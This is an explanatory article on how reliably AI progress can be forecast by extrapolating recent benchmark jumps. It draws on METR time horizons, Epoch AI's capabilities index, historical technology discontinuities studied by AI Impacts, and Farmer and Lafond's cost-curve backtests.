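# How reliable it is to forecast AI progress by extrapolating recent benchmark jumps

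## What it means to extrapolate a benchmark jump

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred mathematics questions or programming problems, used to score and compare AI models. The score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. Because the tasks stay the same while the models change, several years of scores form a trend, which people can extend to predict future scores. People act on these predictions. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), credits one chart of such a trend with helping to set off calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

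Extrapolation is hardest to get right just after a jump, which is a new result well above what the earlier trend predicted for that date. The jump may be a one-off gain, the start of a faster trend, or an artefact of the measurement, and these can look the same on the day the result appears.

### Frontiers, logarithms and scales

Most new models are not the best of their time, since companies also release small and cheap ones. Forecasters therefore tend to follow the frontier, meaning the best score that any model has reached by each date. This still leaves choices. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, drew the frontier in four ways. They kept only the models that beat every earlier model on release, or they kept the main numbered releases of three large companies, record or no record. They also gave every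 day a value instead of every release, either holding the last record flat until the next one or drawing a straight line between the two. (The straight line keeps a burst of frequent releases from looking like a burst of progress.)

Many technological quantities grow by ratios rather than by fixed amounts. The usual summary of such growth is the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. If the quantity is H₀ today and the doubling time is d, after a time t it is H₀ × 2^(t/d). On an ordinary axis, this curve looks nearly flat for years and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same factor, it is a straight line, which is easy to extend, and a change in the growth rate appears as a kink. The horizontal axis need not be time. An experience curve, for example, shows a product's cost falling by a fixed percentage each time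 cumulative production doubles, and it is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that the statistical model behind the chart they study does not use release dates. The exponential growth shown by the chart's straight line is therefore not a law but a pattern people have observed in AI models so far.

Percentage scores are poorly suited to tracking long trends because they cannot exceed 100%. If the best score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 80% in one year, it cannot rise another 30 points the next, however much the models improve. A benchmark is saturated when its best scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models, and Epoch AI says this usually takes one to three years. Forecasters who want a longer run of data mostly use time horizons or capabilities indexes.

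A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt each task against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. (For 29% of the 228 tasks in the set that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, there were no usable times, and an expert's figure had to do.) An AI model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success p on a task of length t:

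log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here β is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and a more capable model has a higher α for the same β. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in much less than two hours, and its chance of success varies from task to task. People often misread the horizon as the time the model works alone, or as even odds on every task of that length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

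A capabilities index is a single scale that researchers build by statistically linking many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, comparing their difficulty using models tested on several of them. Epoch AI chose the units arbitrarily, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a single score means nothing by itself. Differences and slopes are meaningful because a ten-point gain is supposed to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When the index was new, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

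Both measures have error bars, and a new record can easily beat the old one by less than its own margin of error. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the top place on the index with 162.5 points, 0.8 above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The 90% confidence interval Epoch AI gives for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a lead that small doesn't justify changing a trend line.

### Three rules for forecasting after a jump

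If the jump is too big to be that kind of noise, forecasters can interpret it in three ways. The most conservative forecaster returns to the old trend, assuming that the new result is a fluke or that it only brought forward progress that was coming anyway. Another treats the jump as a level shift, a one-off gain that lasts, after which progress continues at the old rate. A new training method would have this effect if it worked only once but every later model inherited it. The boldest forecaster treats the jump as a slope change, a lasting change in the rate of progress, and projects the new rate forward.

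An invented example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose the best model's time horizon has been doubling every 7 months and the trend predicts 60 minutes for today, but a new model reaches 240. A forecaster who thinks the slope has changed calculates a new rate from this point and the last on-trend point, which was about 42 minutes, 3.5 months earlier. Going from 42 to 240 minutes takes two and a half doublings, or one every 1.4 months.

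| Rule | Doubling time from now on | Forecast for 12 months on |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old trend | 7 months | 60 min × 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 hours |
| Level shift | 7 months | 240 min × 2^(12/7) ≈ 13 hours |
| Slope change | 1.4 months | 240 min × 2^(12/1.4) ≈ 1,500 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 1,500 hours is about nine months of a person's work. The old trend forecasts 3.3 hours, which is less than the 4 hours the new model already manages. A frontier chart plots the record, which cannot fall, so returning to the trend means that no model beats 4 hours for 14 months, until the old trend line reaches that level. Historical studies of technology measure a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress it delivered at once, so those 14 months would make this jump a discontinuity of a little over one year.

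The slope-change forecast is by far the most sensitive of the three to measurement error. Suppose the new model's true horizon is 120 minutes and the measurement was too high by a factor of two. Correcting the error halves the level-shift forecast to 6.6 hours, but cuts the slope-change forecast from 1,500 hours to about 71. The slope-change forecast falls further because the error affects both its starting point and its growth rate, where it compounds. In general, if the forecaster looks t months ahead from two points s months apart, an error of a factor of k in the newer point changes the forecast by a factor of k^(1 + t/s). The exponent is 4.4 in this example.

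The choice of the earlier point matters nearly as much. Measuring the same jump from the on-trend point of 12 months ago gives a doubling time of 3.2 months and a forecast of about 52 hours, even though the new model is the same. Any two points define a line, so it takes several more releases to tell whether progress is following it.

With real data, it is harder to tell whether a jump reflects a faster trend or a one-time gain. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that METR's time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically. He thought the data were consistent with either a faster trend or a one-time bump from OpenAI's o3 followed by growth close to the old rate. He forecast a doubling time between the two rates, around 170 days, for the next two years.

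### How to score a forecast

If the best model in the invented example has a horizon of 16 hours after the twelve months, the level-shift forecast is off by about 3 hours, the old trend by 13 and the slope change by 1,500. These point errors, the distances between forecast and outcome, are better measured in doublings, because a three-hour miss is trivial for a forecast of 1,000 hours and enormous for a forecast of one. In doublings, the errors are 0.3, 2.3 and 6.6. To grade a method over many dates, Epoch AI squares such errors, averages them and takes the square root, so that one large miss counts more than several small ones.

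A single number doesn't show how confident the forecaster was. A more careful forecaster might give an interval, such as 80% confidence that the horizon will be between 6 and 30 hours. Interval coverage is the share of such intervals that contain the actual outcome, and for 80% intervals it should be about 80%. Forecasters can easily inflate coverage by giving very wide intervals, such as one minute to one century, so a grader also has to check the width.

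Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. A common way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster needs some knowledge of the events to do better than that on average.

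Judging calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, which AI forecasting does not have yet. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list this lack among the field's main weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Ten forecasts about one model release don't help much, since a single surprise can make all ten wrong. Scores can also depend on who assigns them. If a prediction is vaguely worded, the forecaster's own score (a self-grade) can differ widely from the score other people give it (an outside grade).

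A backtest gets around the shortage of graded forecasts by fitting a forecasting rule to data up to some past date and scoring it on what came after. Epoch AI started with as few as four or five data points, fitted eight candidate curves, and scored each on the later data, mainly by its error over the following six months. It then added one observation and repeated the process. This yields many graded forecasts in an afternoon instead of a decade. However, although the rule is fitted only to the old data, the person who chose which rules to test knows what happened next. Anyone choosing curves in 2026 would include one that can bend in 2024, because several AI trends bent that year.

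### Where forecasts go wrong

Most obviously, an extrapolation can get the rate wrong, for example by assuming the old doubling time still holds after the trend's slope has truly changed. More data usually exposes this error within about a year.

A wrong measuring scale is harder to notice. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. A small improvement can therefore carry a model across that whole range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on the chart. Their curve also predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line did, which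 is a good reason to believe the flat stretch is real. They see no reason why there couldn't be other flat stretches among longer tasks. The longest tasks available take people about 30 hours, so the 1,500-hour forecast above is about fifty times longer than any task METR could have used to check it.

Changing a benchmark's tasks can also shift its scale. After METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, METR (2026) reported that its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 had risen by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 had fallen by 35% and 57%. The gap between GPT-5 and those two models thus widened by factors of 2.4 and 3.6, although the models had not changed. Anyone who combined new measurements with old ones could have mistaken the revision for a jump in ability. The doubling time since 2024 changed less, from 109 days to 89. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon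 trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), varied the human completion times instead of the tasks. The doubling time stayed within 10%, though a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects every model equally cancels out of a long trend, but an error that mainly affects the newest model does not, and a forecast from a recent jump depends on that model.

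Finally, a forecast can be right about a benchmark and wrong about the ability people care about, because the benchmark does not represent that ability. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. Most jobs are not like that, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring covers the whole piece of work instead of only what an automatic test can verify. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute tried six models on real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

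## Sudden jumps in 37 historical technology trends

Older technologies are a good test of these rules because decades of later records show what followed each jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collects such cases. AI Impacts, a small group that researches the future of AI, extended the project until 2020, hoping to learn how often technologies leap ahead and therefore how likely AI is to do so. It called a development a discontinuity if it equaled at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and a large discontinuity if it equaled at least a hundred.

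Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) summarises the project's results for 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ten events jumped more than a century ahead of the earlier trend, and five more jumped ten to a hundred years ahead. These 15 jumps were robust, meaning that they clearly broke with the trend. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the data were so noisy or sparse that this wasn't very surprising.

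AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, so the trends are not a random sample. About fifty suggestions are still unexamined or unfinished. The researchers found large robust jumps in 32% of the trends, which Grace treats as an upper bound because they were looking for jumps. The selection matters less for studying what happened after a jump, because the researchers didn't choose cases by what followed, although people may remember a jump better if it started something big.

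### Turning a jump into years

The researchers measured the size of each jump, or discontinuity, in years. They divided the new progress by the average yearly progress of the earlier trend, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. One example is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance below some temperature. The record for that temperature rose from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 35 in 1986, an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new compound reached 93 kelvin. The extra 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years at the old rate but took one, so the discontinuity is 140 years.

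If a trend looked exponential, the researchers did the same with logarithms, and this choice can matter more than the data. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from half that of TNT to twice as much as TNT. The atomic bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts treats the earlier trend as exponential and calculates a discontinuity of about 7,000 years. A straight line through the same figures would give about three million years. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere had the same problem with record times for travelling round the world. When aircraft took the record from ships and trains in 1931, they were 11 years ahead of the trend calculated in days and 40 years ahead of the trend calculated in logarithms.

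Jumps labelled "robust" are still subject to this uncertainty, because the label reflects one researcher's judgement that the new point lay outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Trends based on old data are also unreliable. Two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 count as jumps of over a thousand years each, quite possibly because nobody recorded the machines in between. Even one of the ten large robust jumps, Egypt's Pyramid of Djoser, relies on Wikipedia figures in which the tallest structures grew from five metres to thirteen in seven thousand years.

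The project's totals differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. They found 88 discontinuities but 63 events, since one event can break several trends. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, set a speed record for passengers and another for military payloads. For the same reason, the ten largest robust events account for 14 discontinuities. Grace's introduction lists 37 trends, while her summary and the main project page list 38. She doesn't explain the difference, and the percentages are based on 38.

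### What followed four of the jumps

The steamship Great Eastern, built in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace had no complete record of the world's largest ships, so she compared it with the Royal Navy's biggest warships and found a discontinuity of about 400 years. But the warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinite size by the late 1860s. The Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

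Sempere found that no ship was longer than the Great Eastern until 1899, 41 years later, and even that one had a smaller tonnage. The Great Eastern was a commercial failure: its owners never filled the holds, and after years of losses they sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable. A forecaster who expected a return to the old trend would have been right that no larger ship was coming soon, but wrong about the wait by a factor of three or ten, depending on the curve used. Anyone who projected further growth from the new record would have done worse.

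By contrast, progress sped up after the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. The fastest liner had averaged about 26 knots in 1909, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown averaged 106 in a converted bomber. AI Impacts calculates that this jump was equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate. The record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic then rose to 174 knots in 1938 and 288 in 1945, about 7 knots a year, compared with roughly 0.2 in the age of steam. Grace thinks the jump came from crossing a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. A forecaster who tracked aircraft instead of ocean crossings could have anticipated both the jump and the faster progress that followed.

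The temperature record for superconductors also kept rising faster than before. After 1987 it rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times the old rate, and it had reached about 125 kelvin by 1988. The 1987 compound belonged to a new family of copper-based ceramics. Physicists had found the first of these in 1986, although they had understood the standard theory to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. That first discovery was only 26 years ahead of the trend, and the researchers didn't consider it a robust jump. It was important because the material was of a new type, which a chart of record temperatures couldn't show.

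These last two cases have enough data to try the three rules from the previous section. The slope-change rule here uses the gap between the last record before the jump and the jump itself.

| Rule | Atlantic record in 1945, forecast from 1919 | Superconductor record in 1988, forecast from 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old trend | 106 knots | 93 kelvin |
| Level shift | 112 knots | 93 kelvin |
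| Slope change | 314 knots | 151 kelvin |
| Outcome | 288 knots | 125 kelvin |

For aircraft, the slope-change rule works very well over 26 years. It takes its rate from a ten-year gap between records, during which planes were improving in ways that anyone tracking only the fastest crossing would have missed. For superconductors, the gap was one year, and the rule's prediction is already 26 kelvin too high a year later. For 1993, the rule predicts 441 kelvin, while progress at 5.7 kelvin a year leads to about 127 kelvin. Progress did speed up, but a forecaster who took the new rate from the jump would have predicted a rate ten times too high.

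Nuclear explosives are harder to classify. The old trend, about one doubling every 500 years, was useless for forecasting after 1945. A table Sempere posted under *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, the transcript of a 2021 debate, lists the hydrogen bomb as another nuclear jump, only seven years after the first atomic bombs. Explosives therefore kept improving, but two jumps are too few to fit a new rate, and AI Impacts' own data stop at the first bombs.

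Whether a jump appears also depends on what is measured. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to make an explosion, so a chart of cost might show no jump. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, which worked for about a month in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend for short messages. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace calculates that a ship would have delivered anything over about 1,400 words sooner.

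### How often a faster rate follows

The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace infers that a jump greatly raises the chance of further fast progress, but she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

Her figure is the share of rate changes that came with a jump, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how often jumps bring a rate change. Of the 20 trends with a discontinuity of ten years or more, about 14 also had a rate change. The share of individual discontinuities that changed the rate may be much lower, because most of the 20 trends had several. If only one changed the rate in each of the 14 trends, the share would be 14 of the 88 discontinuities, or 16%.

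Sparse data can also make jumps seem linked to faster progress. If progress speeds up between two records that are decades apart, the later record looks like a jump even if nothing happened suddenly. Century-by-century figures for book production contain several apparent jumps of this kind, and the one at the printing press is not much bigger than those around it. Better evidence of the press's effect is that the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43.

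The rate of progress can change a great deal even without a large jump. Airspeed records rose by 16 mph a year until 1956, when a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, beat the trend by 19 years. After that they rose by 129 mph a year. Land speed records went from rising by 1.8 mph a year to rising by 164 mph a year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. They showed no discontinuity of ten years against the long-run average, so a forecaster watching only for large jumps would have missed the change.

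A faster rate of progress can also end. Djoser's pyramid was 62.5 metres tall, and within about a century the Egyptians had broken the height record four more times, reaching 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. A forecaster who expected the faster rate to continue would have been right about the direction for only the first hundred years.

This evidence suggests that faster progress is a serious possibility after a large robust jump, but that the jump is a poor measure of how fast it will be. Later records are a better guide to the new rate, and in three of the four cases above, the first of them came one to twenty years after the jump.

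### Why large jumps happen

Most of the causes Grace suggests have little to do with steady technical progress. Nuclear weapons used a recently discovered form of energy and needed a critical mass of material to work at all, and the US government spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on developing them. Brunel seems to have built his ship mostly because he thought it was a good idea. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, set an altitude record perhaps because no one had previously wanted a gun that fired so far with so little accuracy.

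The cause of a jump can help predict what happens after it. When a jump comes from crossing a threshold, as with transatlantic flight, the underlying progress is already under way and likely to continue. A new material or source of energy opens up a field in which nobody has yet tried the easy improvements. An extravagant project only shows what someone was willing to pay for, and if it loses money, the next builder has no reason to go further. This interpretation rests on a few cases, but cause separates the Great Eastern from the other three jumps better than size does. At 400 years, the Great Eastern was a bigger discontinuity than the flight or the superconductor.

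Jumps were also far more common in trends that measured a product feature, such as the size of ships, than in other trends. A feature here is something good that isn't the main point of the product. The 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Grace wonders whether trends jump less when people work harder at improving them directly, but did not test this. If they do, benchmarks that many AI companies compete on should be smoother than most of the trends in her collection.

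The project's two AI trends fit that idea, though they are weak evidence. Ratings of the best chess programs never jumped ahead of their trend by ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a trend based on two years of competition results. A ten-year threshold is also too coarse for modern AI, because it would have missed the 14-month jump in the previous section's invented example.

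### Base rates and the argument over trends

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere estimated how common jumps are in general by looking at 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) had a big one. Guessing that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, he got 4 in 50, which he rounded to a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large robust discontinuity. For technologies that do have one, he put the chance at about 1% a year.

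Sempere warned that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them, and a partial check supports him. A commenter from AI Impacts replied that the group had studied eight of his technologies, seven of which he had marked as plausibly big jumps, and had found discontinuities in only three, all large and robust. Three in seven is close to Sempere's guess of one in three. Individual entries are less reliable. He listed the transistor because of the MOSFET, the type that later made integrated circuits possible, but another commenter pointed to data in which computing power per dollar grew at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

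In September 2021 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether AI would follow such trends. Christiano expected it to develop like semiconductors or solar panels. He said small ideas rarely have a big impact in a large industry without much more work, because many people are already looking for improvements. He expected fast local progress mostly in areas that had received little attention. Yudkowsky replied that an early version can have nearly all the parts of a later one and almost none of its effect, as with the aircraft that came just before the Wright brothers' or chimpanzees before humans. He also objected that people can always find in hindsight some measure on which progress was smooth.

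They tested this on the board game Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players in 2016. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year, and that AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At that rate the gain should have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put it 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead, which was twice his first estimate and just enough to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. He still thought the result fitted his view, since few people had worked on Go before. Yudkowsky had distrusted the first estimate because Christiano had made it in stones, a unit named after Go's handicap system, and Yudkowsky thought ratings were the obvious measure.

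Others in the 2021 discussion disagreed about whether old technologies are any guide to AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued for starting from the base rate, which he put at around 5% for a sudden large impact, and moving away from it only for specific reasons. The new physics behind nuclear weapons would have been such a reason, and he saw no equivalent in AI. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, answered that a bomb's yield depends on physics, and that the history of ships and buildings is almost no help in predicting it. Shah's approach is more useful for benchmarks, because forecasters usually have a trend but no theory of when it will break. But Bensinger's objection does apply to a jump with a known cause, because the cause can be more informative than the average of fifty unrelated technologies.

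Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view yielded few predictions anyone could check. They did find one, on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano roughly extrapolated scores on theorem-proving benchmarks and first put the chance at less than 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at past problems. Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Christiano's Brier score is about 0.85, and Yudkowsky's is about 0.71 if his forecast is taken as 16%. Yudkowsky did somewhat better, but both did far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%. Christiano had noted at the time that theorem proving had received little investment and had hardly any trend to extrapolate, which by his own argument made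 a jump more likely there.

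## Cost curves for more than fifty technologies

Christiano compared AI to semiconductors and solar panels, which both have decades of yearly cost figures. Yearly figures make backtests possible, which scattered records rarely do. Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran thousands of backtests in *How predictable is technological progress?* They collected 66 cost series, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved, from transistors and DNA sequencing to acrylic fibre and Japanese beer. Many are industrial chemicals whose figures stop around 1970 because they come from a business book published in 1972. A series was included mainly because somebody had published it, not because it contained a leap, so the collection is a better guide to ordinary progress than AI Impacts' list.

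### Moore's law as a random walk

Moore's law is Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the generalised version, a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, and the percentage differs between technologies. Solar modules, for example, became about 10% cheaper each year between 1980 and 2013.

Actual costs stray from this path, and there are two ways to model the straying. In one model, each deviation is temporary. After an unusually cheap year, the forecaster expects the next year's cost to be back on the line. In the other, costs follow a random walk with drift:

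y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall), and n_t is that year's random shock. Each year's change is added to the previous year's value, so a shock affects the cost permanently.

The three rules for forecasting after a jump correspond to choices within these models. Returning to the old trend assumes that deviations from it are temporary. A level-shift forecast assumes a random walk with drift estimated from many years of data. A slope-change forecast also assumes a random walk, but estimates the drift from the latest step alone.

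Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average than the trend line with temporary deviations, especially over short periods. This favours treating a jump as lasting rather than expecting it to fade. The evidence is indirect, though, because they averaged over all years and did not look separately at what followed the biggest steps.

### How large the errors should be

The random walk also gives the size of the forecast error, which makes it possible to compare the rules. Suppose the yearly shocks are independent, average zero and all have variance K². The standard deviation K is the technology's volatility. A forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes, written μ̂, and adds τ × μ̂ to the latest figure to forecast τ years ahead. The error is then

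error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (n_{t+1} + … + n_{t+τ})

The first part comes from using a slightly wrong rate for τ years. An average of m independent changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying a quantity by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so this part has variance K²τ²/m. The second part is the sum of τ future shocks, with variance K²τ. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add up:

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

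The table shows this calculation for three years ahead, assuming the forecaster knows the volatility. The last two columns express one standard deviation of error as a multiple of the cost, using the volatilities Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar modules (0.15) and DNA sequencing (0.83).

| Years of data behind the rate | Variance factor, τ + τ²/m | Typical error, solar modules | Typical error, DNA sequencing |
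|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 + 9/20 = 3.45 | factor of 1.3 | factor of 4.7 |
| 3 | 3 + 9/3 = 6 | factor of 1.4 | factor of 7.6 |
| 1 | 3 + 9/1 = 12 | factor of 1.7 | factor of 18 |

More data cannot reduce the first term, because nobody can know future shocks. The second term equals the first when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, and it is larger for longer forecasts. For a forecast ten years ahead, the factors are 15, 43 and 110.

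In practice, the forecaster also has to estimate the volatility, usually from the same few years. This multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance, by a further (m − 1)/(m − 3). That factor is about 1.1 for twenty yearly changes and 2 for five, and with only three the expected squared error is infinite. A single change gives no estimate of volatility, so a forecaster who relies on one cannot tell from the data how wrong the forecast might be.

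Under this model, when the forecaster averages the yearly changes, everything between the first and last figures cancels out, and the estimated drift is just the total change divided by the number of years. Extra observations within the same period help to measure volatility but don't improve the estimate of the drift. This matters for AI, where companies release many models in a short time. Twenty releases over two years give no better an estimate of the drift than the first and last of them alone.

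### Thousands of forecasts from six years of data

For their backtests, Farmer and Lafond took six consecutive years of a technology's costs, which gave five yearly changes. They estimated the drift and volatility from those changes, forecast the cost for each later year up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward a year and repeated this, producing 6,391 forecasts. To pool technologies as different as transistors and beer, they divided each error by the volatility estimated for that forecast.

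Many of the 6,391 forecasts overlap, so they carry much less information than the same number of independent forecasts would. To allow for this, the researchers simulated technologies with records as long as the real ones, ran the same backtests on them, and compared the two sets of errors.

The squared forecast errors grew roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the horizon in years and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. With five yearly changes, the formula implies a typical error about nine times as large at 20 years as at one. But the squared errors were about twice as large as expected if yearly changes were independent, probably because good years tend to follow good years. Of the 45 technologies with usable estimates, 35 showed this positive correlation between neighbouring years.

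They therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + v_t + θv_{t−1}

Here v_t is the new shock in year t, and θ is the share of it that recurs a year later. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly every horizon. The predicted errors were a little too small at one and two years, though within the margin of error.

The distribution of the errors also matched the model's prediction, a Student distribution, which is a bell curve with fatter tails to allow for the volatility being estimated. In 16% to 21% of the simulations, the errors deviated from this curve at least as much as the real errors did, so a deviation of that size is not unusual under the model. With θ set to 0.25, the average of the values estimated from individual technologies, only about 1% of simulations or fewer deviated as much.

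This is a good result for such a simple model, but Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the size of the errors, so some of the agreement is built in. Still, one number could easily have failed to fit both 20 horizons and the shape of the distribution. They also used each technology's whole history to decide whether it had improved, and dropped 13 series that had not, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop, so real forecasts would probably have done somewhat worse.

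### What correlated steps change

For the correlated model, the variance of the error becomes

σ²[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

where σ² is the variance of the new shocks and K² = (1 + θ²)σ². With θ at 0.63, the three-year factors in the table change from 3.45, 6 and 12 to about 5.5, 8.7 and 11.1. The forecast from 20 years of data gets worse because shocks now partly repeat instead of averaging out. The forecast from one step gets slightly better because that step now contains some information about the next. It still has twice the variance of the forecast from 20 years.

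The correlated model also predicts some momentum after a jump. At θ = 0.63, the correlation between one year's change and the next is θ/(1 + θ²), or 0.45. If costs fall 20 percentage points more than usual in one year, a forecaster who knows only this should expect them to fall about 9 points more than usual the next year, and at the usual rate after that. This may overstate the momentum, because many of the cost figures are yearly averages, and averaging alone makes consecutive changes more similar. When Farmer and Lafond used the correlation to adjust their forecasts, the errors shrank by only a few percent, even one year ahead.

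### Costs and cumulative production

Time may not be what lowers costs. The experience curve ties them to cumulative production instead, and is also called Wright's law after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes in 1936. If x is the logarithm of cumulative production, meaning everything the industry has made so far, then

y = y₀ + ωx

and the constant ω determines how much each doubling saves. For solar modules, ω is about −0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), a saving of 23%. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested this rule on 51 of the 53 technologies. They left out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown.

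When production grows exponentially, the two laws give the same forecast. If x rises by a constant amount r each year, y changes by ωr each year, which is Moore's law with a drift of μ = ωr. For solar modules, r was 0.318, so the experience curve implies a drift of −0.38 × 0.318, or about −0.121, the same as the drift measured directly from the cost figures. If r never varies, the formula for the variance of the error is also the same.

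Real production doesn't grow that steadily, but cumulative production nearly does, because one year's output is a small part of the total. Lafond and colleagues estimate that if production grows by an average of g a year with volatility σ_q, the yearly growth of cumulative production has a volatility of about σ_q√tanh(g/2), which is about 22% of σ_q when g = 10%. This makes the experience curve hard to distinguish from a simple time trend, since variation in production is what would separate the two.

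In their backtests, Lafond and colleagues again used five yearly changes, and gave the experience curve the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have. Even so, the experience curve was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, and most of its advantage was at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to judge by. The two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

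The researchers set θ's counterpart in this model to 0.19, the average of the individual estimates, and found that the errors were compatible with it. They noted that fitting the errors directly might suggest about 0.4. The amount of correlation is therefore uncertain, which makes the width of any forecast interval uncertain too. Over long periods, a value of 0.19 makes the intervals about 17% wider than independent steps would, and 0.63 makes them 38% wider.

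The choice between the laws matters when production growth changes. If production causes costs to fall, a government that doubles the growth rate of cumulative production also doubles the yearly rate of cost reduction, and a time trend would miss this. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation is well established but the causation is not. Cheaper products also sell more, so falling costs may partly cause the growth in production.

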